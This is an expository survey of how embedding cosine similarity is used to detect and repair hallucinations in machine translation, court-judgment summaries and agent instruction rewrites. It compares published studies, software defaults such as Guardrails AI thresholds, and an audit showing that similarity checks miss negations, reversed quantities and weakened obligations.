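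Translation also makes the comparison simpler. The system translates one sentence at a time, so each output can be compared directly with its source sentence. A summary filter has to search the article for a counterpart, and a 40-sentence article gives an invented sentence 40 possible matches. A faithful sentence may have no single counterpart because it merges several source sentences, like the one about the library's repair bill, or generalises from them, as "the building needs work" would.

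Scores are also easier to interpret in translation. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) shuffled a set of human translations and compared each with the unrelated one that took its place. The cosine similarities between their SONAR embeddings clustered near zero. A fully detached translation should score about as low, while a faithful one should score near the top of the scale. In a summary, however, invented and faithful sentences can have similar scores, as in the library example.

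### The advantage shrinks in other languages

*HalOmi* also tested whether the German-English result holds for other language pairs. Its measure resembles AUROC but also rewards ranking severe hallucinations above mild ones. LaBSE averaged 0.78 over the 18 translation directions and the translation system's own confidence averaged 0.79, so LaBSE no longer had the large lead it had in 2022. For hallucinations and omissions together, LaBSE averaged 0.83 in the ten directions between English and widely used languages, but only 0.67 in the six between English and Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba. Entailment fell to about chance in those six, at 0.52.

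BLASER 2.0-QE performed better, with 0.85 and 0.79. It is trained to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning from their SONAR embeddings, rather than taking the cosine, and its scores range from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) applied a threshold to this score to collect hallucinated translations, then used them as examples of what a language model should avoid.

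### Comparing with a reference text

Embeddings also did respectably in SHROOM, a 2024 competition on detecting hallucinations. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,000 short outputs from systems that translated, paraphrased or defined words. Five annotators judged whether a reference text supported each output, and the majority decided the label. The organisers left out summarisation because they considered annotating it too unreliable. They also noted that a summary only has to follow from its source, whereas in translation and paraphrase either the source or the human-written target can serve as the reference.

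Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2024), in *IRIT-Berger-Levrault at SemEval-2024*, computed the cosine similarity between each output and its reference. For each of six embedding models, they tried thresholds from 0.60 to 0.95 on labelled examples and kept the most accurate one. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.75 to 0.90, so a threshold that suits one model can be wrong for another. Their best model, Sentence-T5 XL, used a threshold of 0.85 or 0.86 and was right on 78% of test items in both of the competition's tracks.

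| Method | Track without access to the generating model | Track with access |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "not a hallucination" | 59.3% | 63.3% |
| Organisers' baseline, a prompted language model | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| Sentence-T5 XL with a threshold | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Best entry | 84.7% | 81.3% |

The score is better than it looks, because the annotators split three to two on about 30% of the items. But the method had an advantage that a summary filter lacks. For translations and definitions, the reference was the human-written target, which contained what the output should have said. The equivalent for a summary would be a human-written summary of the same article, and if one existed, there would be little need to generate another. For paraphrases, a quarter of the items, the reference was the source itself, but a paraphrase, unlike a summary, should be equivalent to its source.

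The choice of model and threshold affected the result here too. Fallah, Gooran and colleagues (2024), in *SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06*, compared outputs with the same references using LaBSE and reached 66% and 71% in the two tracks, while an entailment model reached 78% in both. They fixed the LaBSE threshold at 0.5 without tuning it, which may account for part of the gap. But the entailment scores also followed the annotators' level of agreement more closely, with rank correlations, which don't depend on a threshold, of 0.69 and 0.66 against 0.46 and 0.43 for LaBSE.

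### Similarity as one signal among several

Newer work uses similarity to supplement other signals. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) combined three signals to check translations into English from Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka. The first was the LaBSE similarity between source and translation, with any score below 0.80 counting as a divergence in meaning. The second was the translation system's confidence, and the third was a detector they had trained to mark individual hallucinated words.

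They had no labelled hallucinations, so they made some by damaging good English translations. They swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with their opposites, exchanged subject and object, or had a translation model rewrite the sentence with a high degree of randomness. On 3,017 test sentences, half of them damaged, the results were:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LaBSE similarity alone | 0.882 |
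| System's confidence alone | 0.880 |
| Trained detector alone | 0.972 |
| Best combination | 0.979 |

The best combination gave the detector a weight of 0.9, LaBSE 0.1 and confidence 0. Adding LaBSE improved the ranking slightly, but the F1 of the final decisions stayed at 0.963. When LaBSE had a weight of 0.6, F1 fell to 0.871.

The errors included wrong names and numbers, but the AUROC of 0.882 does not show how well similarity detects those in particular, because many of the damaged sentences contained more than one kind of error and the paper gives no LaBSE results by type. The damage also left traces in the English, since a version of the detector without access to the Sinhala source still reached 0.850.

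Obeysekara and Jayatilleke then applied the 0.80 threshold to real output. Eight systems each translated 1,485 sentences, and the number of translations scoring below the threshold ranged from 25 to 326 per system. Nobody labelled these translations, so the number of hallucinations among them is unknown.

Additions by language models can also be hard to detect because they can be short and plausible. In an example from Vasileva and Sim, who work for a translation company, the English source mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" and the Dutch translation adds that the program is North Korea's. In their first experiments, LaBSE could not reliably detect insertions of this size. They then tried matching individual words and flagging any run of two or more words in the translation that had no counterpart in the source. On 197 English-to-Italian segments, this method caught 17 of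 22 additions, but it also flagged 59 segments in which the translators had marked no additions.

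## Court judgments: replacing unsupported names instead of deleting sentences

Deleting a summary sentence because of one wrong name can also remove correct information. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024) kept such sentences in *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement*. They had language models summarise court judgments, then replaced each name or number missing from the judgment with the most similar one in it. They call the corrected ChatGPT version chatgpt-SS, for "semantic similarity".

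The researchers tested the method on 100 judgments of the Indian Supreme Court, averaging about 4,800 words, and 100 of the UK Supreme Court, averaging about 14,500. Each judgment came with a reference summary of roughly 1,000 words. Legal experts wrote the summaries for the Indian cases, and the court published those for the UK cases. Most judgments were too long for ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) to process at once, so the researchers split them into pieces of up to 1,024 words and joined the summaries of the pieces.

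The uncorrected summaries contained serious errors. One cited a section of the Indian Penal Code that the judgment never mentions. Another said a British agency was trying to recover £4.5m from a woman, but the judgment mentions US$2.5m and, separately, a clause 4.5.

### Exact matching finds the error, similarity picks the repair

The correction has four steps:

1. spaCy, a software library that recognises names and numbers, lists those in the judgment ($V_j$) and those in the summary ($V_s$).
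2. The items in $V_s$ that are not in $V_j$ form the set $V_r$, which the method treats as hallucinated.
3. BERT turns every item in $V_r$ and $V_j$ into an embedding.
4. Each item $r$ in $V_r$ gives way to the item in $V_j$ with the highest cosine similarity:

$$r\;\longrightarrow\;\arg\max_{v\in V_j}\cos\big(e(r),e(v)\big)$$

The method replaces numbers only with other numbers. The paper gives no such rule for other types, so a town's name could in principle replace a person's. The method also has no threshold, so it inserts the closest item however poor the match.

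Because detection uses exact matching, the method can find errors that a sentence filter misses. In the library example, the false figure of 41,000 visits barely lowered the sentence's similarity score, but this method would flag it because 41,000 isn't in the newspaper report. To correct the error, the method would then have to choose 14,000 over the three sums of money. It would miss the invented strike, since that sentence has no wrong name or number. It might also damage the faithful sentence about the repair bill, which says "more than three times". The word "three" isn't in the report, so the method might replace it with a visitor count, even though the inference is correct.

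### Two corrections from one judgment

Both corrected extracts in the paper come from a 1952 case about a tenant, W.H. King, whom prosecutors accused of taking money to hand over his Bombay flat. A summary said he first demanded Rs. 30,000, then reduced this to Rs. 26,500. The method changed the second figure to Rs. 29,500, which matches the judgment in *W.H. King vs Republic Of India And Another* (Aiyar, 1952). The judgment contains seven other sums of money, including the Rs. 30,500 that police recovered from King's car, so the wrong figure's BERT embedding had to be closer to that of the right figure than to any of the others. Tests by Deng and colleagues showed that embedding models are poor at telling numbers apart, so a single success is weak evidence that the method usually picks the right sum.

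The other summary credited the ruling to a judge called "Chandrasekhar A. Lama" and dated it February 1, 2020. The correction replaced the name with that of the actual author, "Aiyar, N. Chandrasekhara", written surname first as in the court's list of judges. It left the year as 2020, although the court decided the case in 1952. Since 2020 appears nowhere in the judgment, the published steps should have replaced it too, and the paper doesn't explain why they didn't.

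### Scores that rise by construction

Deroy and colleagues compared the summaries before and after correction. NEPrec is the share of a summary's names that also occur in the source, and NumPrec is the equivalent share for numbers. SummaC uses an entailment model to estimate whether the source supports each sentence. The metrics in the last three rows measure agreement with the reference summary.

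| Measure | Indian cases, before | After | UK cases, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEPrec (names) | 0.901 | 0.929 | 0.900 | 0.957 |
| NumPrec (numbers) | 0.956 | 0.984 | 0.952 | 0.986 |
| SummaC (entailment) | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.635 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 (shared word pairs) | 0.186 | 0.192 | 0.163 | 0.167 |
| ROUGE-L F1 (longest shared word sequence) | 0.214 | 0.230 | 0.211 | 0.218 |
| BERTScore | 0.624 | 0.636 | 0.640 | 0.653 |

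These figures are for ChatGPT. NEPrec, NumPrec and SummaC also rose for the other two models whose summaries were corrected. The researchers conclude that the approach is "quite effective in improving the quality of generated summaries", but note that it can't correct every error and that a legal expert should still check the output.

The gains in NEPrec and NumPrec are weak evidence that the corrections were right. Both scores measure whether items in the summary appear in the source, and the method replaces items that don't with items that do. If a summary has 20 names and one is invented, its NEPrec is 0.95. Replacing the invented name raises the score to 1.00 whether the new name is the correct judge's or the defendant's. The scores should reach 1.00 if the method replaces every unsupported item, but surprisingly they didn't. Either the method missed some items, as it did the year 2020,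 or spaCy divided the edited text differently on the second pass.

SummaC is better evidence because it does more than look names up. But its gains are small, and shared words can raise an entailment model's score, so a name taken from the source can raise it even when the name is wrong. A wrong replacement can also raise ROUGE, because the reference summaries take their names from the judgment.

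One of the ROUGE gains looks too large to come from the replacements alone. On the Indian cases, ROUGE-L recall rose from 0.209 to 0.227, or about 17 more matching words for a 932-word reference summary. ChatGPT's uncorrected summaries averaged 16.5 names, about a tenth of them unsupported, so replacing those could add perhaps five matching words. Numbers and repeated names may account for some of the rest. The corrected summaries may also have come from a new run of the model, which would change other wording too.

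Nobody reported how many replacements were correct. Three senior law students rated summaries from five systems on 25 judgments per collection, but they did not rate any corrected summaries. Their ratings give another reason to doubt the automatic scores. CaseSummarizer, which copies sentences from the judgment, scored a perfect 1.0 on NEPrec, NumPrec and SummaC. But on the Indian cases, the students rated its factuality 3.64 out of 5, lower than the 4.20 they gave a ChatGPT version that accepts longer inputs, whose NEPrec was 0.944.

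The stronger argument for replacement is that it preserves content. Deroy and colleagues also tried prompting ChatGPT to avoid hallucinations. On the Indian cases, this raised NEPrec to 0.917 and SummaC to 0.600, nearly as much as replacement did, but ROUGE-2 F1 fell from 0.186 to 0.128. The summaries also became less specific, with an average of 13.9 names instead of 16.5.

### A wrong judge who is harder to spot

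Another summary in the paper, of a Punjab land case, names "M. L. Mehta" as the judge. No judge of that name appears in the judgment, but an advocate called K. L. Mehta does. The researchers didn't run their correction on this summary. If they had, it would probably have chosen K. L. Mehta, whose name differs by one initial, and the summary would still have named the wrong person as the judge.

The new error would be harder to find than the old one. A reader who searches the judgment for "M. L. Mehta" finds nothing and knows that something is wrong, but a search for "K. L. Mehta" succeeds, and only someone who reads the passage will notice that he was arguing the case. The change would still raise the NEPrec score.

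In the King case, the invented name shared most of "Chandrasekhara" with the right one, and BERT could use that overlap to match them. If the summary had credited a Justice Sharma instead, the method would still have had to choose a name. The judgment names five Supreme Court judges, two judges from the High Court below, the lawyers and the parties, and only one of these people wrote it.

Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used nearly the same swap to create errors on purpose. They replaced dates, sums and other quantities in XSum reference summaries with random ones of the same type from the article, then trained a model to spot the replacements. It caught about 71% of them, judging by the first word of each. That figure may overstate how well the model detects errors, because fewer than 16% of the test set's original summaries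 contain quantities that also appear in the article. The model could therefore do well by flagging any quantity in a summary that also appears in the article.

They used the model to choose among several candidate summaries, without editing any of them. Three volunteers then compared the model's choice with the system's original choice in 37 cases where the two differed mainly in one quantity. All three agreed in 19 cases, preferring the model's choice in 12 and the original in 7. In one of those seven, the model's choice gave a three-year-old crash victim's age as six.

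### Backing up and writing again

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, correct hallucinations while the model is still writing. They argue that the error often starts before the wrong word. In their example, the source describes life with a dog but doesn't include where the writer lives. Once the model has written "I live in", it has to name a place, and any place would be invented. Their method, CoBa, goes back and replaces "in" with "with", which leads to "I live with my dog".

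CoBa flags a token if the model gave it a low probability. A variant called CoBa-d also flags a token $v$ that is far from every token $c$ in the source $C$:

$$d(v,C)=\min_{c\in C}\big[1-\cos(e(v),e(c))\big]>\varphi$$

This is the sentence filter's best-match rule applied to single tokens, with distance in place of similarity. The distance threshold $\varphi$ is 0.5 for Google's open model Flan-T5, so a token needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with something in the source. For Meta's LLaMA, $\varphi$ is 0.9, which requires a similarity of only 0.1.

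When CoBa flags a token, it removes that token and tries another. If no acceptable token exists, it also removes the previous one and continues from there, recording rejected options so that it doesn't repeat them. After ten times as many steps as the maximum summary length, it writes the summary without checks. This happened in fewer than 3% of cases at moderate thresholds.

The table shows average AlignScore, a trained model's rating of how well the source supports a summary. Ordinary decoding here means always taking the most probable next token.

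| Model and news collection | Ordinary decoding | CoBa (probability only) | CoBa-d (with distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Newsroom | 0.765 | 0.821 | 0.865 |
| Flan-T5, XSum | 0.723 | 0.752 | 0.791 |
| Flan-T5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.840 | 0.869 | 0.884 |
| LLaMA, Newsroom | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.729 |
| LLaMA, XSum | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.805 |
| LLaMA, CNN/DailyMail | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.759 |

The distance rule raises AlignScore a fair amount for Flan-T5 and very little for LLaMA, where the threshold was much looser. AlignScore doesn't measure distance between tokens, so these gains are less circular than the ones in NEPrec. Some of them may still come from copying, because a distance limit pushes the model towards the source's words. On Newsroom with Flan-T5, tightening $\varphi$ from 0.9 to 0.5 raised AlignScore from 0.825 to 0.865, and tightening it further to 0.1 added only 0.002.

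On Newsroom, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference summaries, fell slightly with CoBa-d, from 0.312 to 0.306. On XSum it rose from 0.422 to 0.462, but Liu and colleagues had put each reference sentence back at the top of its article, so copying from the article would raise that score. They evaluated the corrected summaries with automatic scores, not human ratings.

CoBa's extra steps take time, but much less than Lookahead, the main alternative tested, which drafts possible continuations before choosing each token. Lookahead took 108 hours to write 5,000 Newsroom summaries. CoBa was more than ten times faster and reached a higher AlignScore. The larger practical drawback is that CoBa needs control over the model during generation, while a filter or a name replacement needs only the finished text.

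### What the repairs keep and what they miss

Deleting the sentence about King's demand would have removed the original Rs. 30,000 and the reason for the payment along with the wrong figure. Replacing only the wrong figure keeps both. Regeneration keeps less of the original sentence, but the new words have to make sense together. In one of CoBa's examples, the source text is a preview of a film review that names the director, Rian Johnson, but not the reviewer. Ordinary decoding produced "The Boston Globe's review of 'Looper' by John Sutter", and CoBa produced "The Boston Globe reviews 'Looper' by Rian Johnson". Replacing only Sutter's name would have left a sentence that seems to credit the review to Johnson, or to Bruce Willis, who is also named in the text.

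Both kinds of repair can miss an error made entirely of words from the source. The Supreme Court set aside King's conviction, writing that it "cannot be sustained". A summary saying that the court sustained the conviction and the fine of Rs. 30,000 would contain only names and numbers found in the judgment, so the replacement method would change nothing. CoBa's distance rule would also accept the summary, because every important word has a close match in the source. Both checks would likewise miss a real judge placed in the wrong role. CoBa's probability rule might catch such errors if the model gave the wrong words a low probability, but would miss them if the probability was high. Neither method restores information the summary left out.

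Newer methods use a language model to do the rewriting, so the repair can take account of who did what. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) tested two of them with GPT-4o-mini on 819 news summaries from a benchmark built by altering names and relations. One method, RARR, looks up outside evidence and makes small edits. The other, Chain-of-Verification, has the model write questions about its draft, answer them separately and revise. Outside evidence can make a summary more factually accurate while adding facts that aren't in its source.

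In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), a detector marks the unsupported passages and a model rewrites only those. The detector then checks the new version, and the process repeats until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a limit. Any error the detector misses therefore remains in the summary. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns that a model that checks its own summary may repeat the faulty reasoning that produced the error.

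## Cosine thresholds in shipped software and the errors they pass

Developers can add a similarity filter to a program without building or testing one. Guardrails AI, a company that publishes software for checking language-model output, offers one for summaries. Its documentation, *Extracted Summary Sentences Match* (2024), gives a default threshold but no error rates. The best evidence on such thresholds comes from checks on other kinds of text, where the thresholds missed errors that kept most of the original wording.

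### A ready-made check for summary sentences

The check measures the cosine similarity between a summary's sentences and the original text, using an OpenAI embedding model by default. The default threshold is 0.7, although both code examples in the documentation use 0.8. In the library example, either threshold would produce the same errors as 0.65 did.

Developers choose what the software does after a failed check. It can request a new answer from the model, remove the failing text or stop with an error, among other options. The default, "noop" (no operation), leaves the summary unchanged, so a developer who keeps this default gets a flag at most.

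Guardrails AI warns that the check "will give false negatives" if a summary is correct but abstractive, that is, if it rephrases the source instead of copying it. In error detection, these are usually called false alarms, because the check rejects supported sentences. The warning applies to a large share of likely uses, since language models usually rephrase unless the prompt asks for quotations. Guardrails AI's *Extractive Summary* repeats the warning for a version that matches wording instead of embeddings. That version then adds the matching source sentences to the summary and cites them, which suits a summary made of quotations.

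Guardrails AI's *Provenance Embeddings* (2024) describes a related check with a much looser default. It splits the sources and the generated text into pieces, then measures the cosine distance (one minus the similarity) from each generated piece to the nearest source pieces. A piece passes if the distance is below a threshold, which is 0.8 by default. A similarity of just over 0.2 is therefore enough, and every sentence in the library example would pass, including the one about the strike. The documentation's example uses a distance of 0.2, which requires a similarity of 0.8. A developer who copied the value 0.8 from the summary check to this one would turn a strict rule into a very loose one.

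The third check, in Guardrails AI's *Similar To Document* (2024), compares a whole text with a whole document. Its stated purpose is to compare new output with an earlier answer known to be good, but Guardrails AI's example summariser uses it to compare a summary with its source, at a threshold of 0.60. The summary gets a single score, so the check cannot pick out an unsupported sentence, and a failure removes the whole summary.

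Scott Frias collected several defaults from other libraries in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an audit from August 2026. The table below includes LlamaIndex and LangChain, two widely used libraries for building applications on language models.

| Software | Question for the check | Similarity that counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI, summary sentences | Does this sentence match the source? | 0.70 |
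| Guardrails AI, provenance | Do the sources support this text? | 0.20 |
| Guardrails AI, whole document | Is this text close to a known document? | 0.70 |
| LlamaIndex, answer grader | Is this answer correct? | 0.80 |
| LangChain, redundancy filter | Does this document repeat another? | 0.95 |
| Drift guard in a working agent system | Does this rewrite still give the same instruction? | 0.60 |

### A guard that flagged nothing

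Frias tested the drift guard most thoroughly. The guard is part of an agent system, in which a language model carries out tasks with little supervision. It compares an instruction with a rewritten version and should flag any change in meaning. Frias ran it on 56 edits that changed the meaning and 15 faithful rewrites, and it flagged none of them.

One edit changed "withhold" to "administer" in the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". The original and edited instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608.

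The guard flags text that scores below 0.60, but the lowest-scoring edit had a similarity of 0.832, so the guard caught none of the 56 edits. With the same embedding model, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 would also have passed them all. Raising the threshold further would not have helped much, because the edits scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, which overlaps the range of 0.869 to 0.993 for faithful rewrites. Frias measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful texts accepted and the share of altered texts rejected. A guard that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and even a threshold tuned on the test examples reached no more than 0.58.

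The edits came in two sets. The second was written in a separate session without access to the first set or the code. The table shows AUROC by type of edit. A value below 0.5 means the edited instructions tended to score closer to the original than the faithful rewrites did.

| Edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
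| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Missing condition | 0.480 | 0.467 |

These figures are rough because the first set had only five faithful rewrites and the second had ten. Still, the guard did worse on quantities and obligations than on negation, the error people most often blame embeddings for missing. The low quantity scores fit Deng and colleagues' results on numbers. A score of 0.000 means that every faithful rewrite moved the embedding further than changing "must" to "should" did, not that this change left the embedding untouched. The faithful rewrites had changed more words.

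### Separating wording from meaning

Reversing a statement often takes a change of one word, while restating it in different words replaces most of them. Frias measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Typical reversals scored about 0.72 against the original, and full restatements about 0.06. On a test set with this pattern, a program that only counted shared words would rate every reversal as closer to the original than every faithful restatement. If embeddings do poorly on such a set, it is therefore unclear whether they miss the change in meaning or just respond more strongly to the change in wording.

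To separate the two, Frias varied meaning and word overlap independently. Here is an invented version of the design, starting from "The council voted to close the library":

| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | The council has voted to close the library. | Councillors decided that Mill Street's library should shut. |
| **Reversed meaning** | The council voted not to close the library. | Councillors decided that Mill Street's library should survive. |

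Both sentences in the left column have a Jaccard similarity of 0.86 with the original, and both in the right column have 0.08. Score differences within a column therefore can't come from word overlap. The natural test would compare the bottom-left sentence with the top-right one, so meaning and word overlap would both change.

The real test had ten starting texts for each of two tasks and four variants of each text, for 80 pairs. One task was to decide whether two hypotheses were the same, and the other was whether a rewrite kept a constraint. Frias ran nine configurations of seven embedding models. The natural comparison gave an AUROC of 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and never more than 0.040. The same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815 when compared within columns. The near-zero results came from how the test paired its sentences, so they did not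 show that embeddings rank meanings backwards.

Frias made this mistake too. An early headline result was that reversals moved embeddings less than restatements did in all 180 comparisons. A later review of the paper's claims found that this result came from comparing high-overlap reversals with low-overlap restatements. When overlap was matched, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

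### Good rankings, poor thresholds

Filters have the most trouble telling a reversal from a paraphrase when both share most of the original's words. Two open embedding models, bge and mxbai, did well on this comparison, with AUROCs of 0.900 and 0.895 on the hypotheses and 0.790 and 0.820 on the constraints. Nobody had tuned either model for the audit, so ordinary embeddings can carry useful information about reversal. The samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the best result ran from 0.73 to 1.00.

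When Frias compared texts with matched overlap, the drift guard's own embedding model did no better than chance, scoring 0.535 for hypotheses and 0.440 for constraints. The guard used a shortened embedding of 256 numbers, but the full-length version did about as badly. The choice of embedding model mattered a great deal, as it did in translation.

Even a model that ranks meanings well can fail with a fixed threshold. Suppose a model gives high-overlap paraphrases 0.95 and high-overlap reversals 0.88, but low-overlap paraphrases 0.70 and low-overlap reversals 0.62. Paraphrases score higher than reversals at both levels of overlap, but a threshold of 0.90 rejects the low-overlap paraphrases, and a threshold of 0.66 accepts the high-overlap reversals. In the audit, the best thresholds for the two levels of overlap differed by a median of 0.264.

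Frias then applied five thresholds found in real software or vendor advice, from 0.30 to 0.95, to the nine configurations and two tasks. Balanced accuracy over the 90 combinations had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.700. Poorly placed thresholds probably explain part of this low accuracy. Using the best single threshold instead of the best one for each level of overlap lowered balanced accuracy by only 0.05 to 0.15, but the right single value depends on the embedding model, and a library's default may have to work for many models.

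The library components also made errors at their default settings. The LlamaIndex answer grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model, and accepted correct answers at most 17.5 percentage points more often. LangChain's filter removes near-duplicate documents, so its threshold works in the opposite direction from a summary filter's. In 20% to 90% of cases, it deleted a document that contradicted the one it supposedly repeated. Frias read the automated tests for four components and found no test that paired texts with similar wording and opposite meanings.

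### Repairs that failed on new texts

Frias tried two repairs on the drift guard's examples, after choosing all the settings on the 80 matched pairs. The first replaced the guard's embedding model with mxbai, one of the two strongest. Balanced accuracy was 0.485 on the first set of edits and 0.433 on the second, both below the 0.5 from accepting everything.

The second repair combined cosine similarity with word overlap in a logistic regression, so that texts sharing many words could be held to a higher similarity threshold. It scored 0.750 on the first set but only 0.533 on the second, where Frias had predicted it would reach 0.70. In the first set, faithful rewrites had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.33 with their originals, against about 0.65 for the harmful edits. In the second, the faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so overlap no longer reliably distinguished them from harmful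 edits. A developer who had tested only on the first set might well have released the repaired guard. An entailment model's AUROC also fell, from 0.831 to 0.533, though the second set is too small to establish how well such models work.

Another pipeline in the audit changed the geometry instead. It projected finished embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits some specially trained models, and measured distances there. For embeddings $u$ and $v$ of length 1, the new distance reduces to

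$$d_c(u,v)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\,\operatorname{arcosh}\!\Big(1+\sinh^2(2\sqrt{c})\,\big(1-\cos(u,v)\big)\Big)$$

where the positive constant $c$ sets the curvature. Cosine similarity is the only part of the formula that depends on the texts, and the distance always falls as the cosine rises. The ranking therefore stays exactly the same, as it does with rescaled BERTScore.

The audit is small, with only ten pairs for each combination of task, meaning and overlap. One language model generated the texts, which were short software and clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled the pairs. All 56 edits altered an existing instruction, whereas summaries can also contain wholly invented sentences, such as the library strike, which similarity catches more easily. The result of 0 out of 56 is therefore evidence about small changes to the source's wording, and only weak evidence about a filter's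 overall catch rate on summaries.

### Negation, opposites and swapped roles

A larger experiment measured how embedding models respond to particular kinds of change. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, started with pairs of paraphrases and created a third sentence that resembled the first but differed in meaning. Their program made the third sentence in four steps:

1. A parser turned the sentence into a graph showing who does what to whom.
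2. A rule changed the graph, for example by swapping two participants or adding a negation.
3. A language model turned the altered graph back into a sentence.
4. An entailment model compared the result with the original, and the program kept it only if the model was more than 90% confident that the two contradicted each other.

Two people checked 200 of the altered sentences, and each found that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. The researchers then tested 29 embedding models on about 13,000 sets of three sentences, each containing an original, a true paraphrase and an altered version. A model failed on a set if it scored the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the paraphrase.

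| Change | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | Officials earn more than the prime minister → earn less | 31.0% |
| Negation | It is a complete mystery → it is not | 29.2% |
| Swapped roles | The snake bites the tiger → the tiger bites the snake | 20.8% |
| Removed element | The reason for the crash is not known → was known | 10.3% |
| More general word | Snake → animal | 8.7% |

The last two kinds of change are normal in summaries, which leave out details and generalise. But the program kept only contradictions, so those rows mostly describe unusual cases, such as the removal of "not", and don't show how a filter would treat a legitimate shortening.

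The models also failed far more often on one collection of paraphrases than on the other, which the percentages don't show. PAWS paraphrases had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.90 with the original, and the models failed on about 8% of them on average. For the paraphrases written by ChatGPT, the overlap was only 0.40 and the average failure rate was about 42%. This fits the drift guard audit, where models separated reversals from paraphrases much better when both shared the original's wording. The PAWS failure rate may be too low, though, because turning a graph back into a sentence also changes the wording, so an altered sentence could share fewer words with the original than the paraphrase did.

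On the ChatGPT paraphrases, the best model (sentence-t5-large) failed 18% of the time and the worst 67%. LaBSE, which had an AUROC of 0.917 for translation hallucinations, scored only 0.536 here. A detached translation differs from its source in almost everything, while these sentences differ in one respect. A developer also can't rely on a general leaderboard to choose a model. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.54 between their ranking and that of MTEB, a standard benchmark for embeddings. Of the 29 models, the one ranked highest on MTEB came 19th in their test.

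Newer embedding models still have trouble with simple negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated version and with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", a paraphrase that human raters considered almost equivalent. Eight of nine recent models gave the negated version a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

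That headline was a hard case. Across all the pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent, eight recent models scored the paraphrase higher than the negation 77% of the time on average. For pairs that people rated as roughly similar, the negation scored higher about half the time. Cao concludes that the models treat a sentence and its negation as roughly similar in meaning, which is consistent with the human rating scale, where sentences get credit for sharing a topic. A summary filter would then give a negated copy of a source sentence about the same score as a loose paraphrase, and many faithful summary sentences are loose paraphrases.

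### Training on opposites can make search worse

Training can lower the similarity between sentences with opposite meanings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* trained MPNet, a common embedding model, on about 248,000 examples written by a language model. Each example had an original sentence, a hedged version to pull closer and a negated version to push away. Before training, "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After training, the similarities were 0.39 and 0.85.

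The average score on four negation tests rose from 32.1 to 54.2. The average over 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but the score on the retrieval datasets among them, which test finding relevant documents for a query, fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

The training examples create another problem for summaries. The researchers treated "I will probably go to school" as a match for "I will go to school". Training on such pairs could raise the similarity score between a source that says a treatment may help and a summary that says it helps, even though the summary claims more certainty than the source supports.

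In another experiment, reported in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four embedding models on ordinary search data, with and without altered sentences as examples of what should not match. The alterations included negation, changes of order or role, and reversed spatial relations. On search tasks outside the training data, adding these examples lowered the score for the top ten results by 8% to 9% in three small models and by 40%, from 0.543 to 0.324, in a larger one. The added examples did make the altered sentences less similar to the originals, but the effect was clearer for negation and spatial relations than for changes of order and role.

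Ralev and colleagues explain the conflict with earlier theoretical work on cosine similarity. Search works best when a text's embedding stays close to the embeddings of the things it mentions. The theory implies that the embedding of a text with parts $x_1$ and $x_2$ then approaches their normalised sum:

$$e(x_1x_2)\approx\frac{e(x_1)+e(x_2)}{\lVert e(x_1)+e(x_2)\rVert}$$

To the extent that a model embeds a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, word order has little effect, and "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get nearly the same embedding. Some models distinguish such reversals successfully, which shows that real embeddings depart from this idealised description.

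The loss matters for summary filters because they search for a passage to compare with each summary sentence, and a model that is worse at search may pick the wrong one. Neither experiment measured this on summaries, where the search covers one document instead of a large collection.

Comparing tokens avoids reducing a sentence to one embedding, but the results depend on how the tokens are compared. Ralev and colleagues tested MaxSim, which takes the best match for each token, much as BERTScore does. It improved search results but gave altered sentences almost the same scores as identical ones, because swapping two words still leaves each with a good match. A small neural network that took the whole grid of token similarities as input could also use the positions of the matches, and it scored the altered sentences much lower. But the test sentences came from the same generated dataset as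 the training examples, and the second repair to the drift guard shows how much performance can drop on texts from another source.

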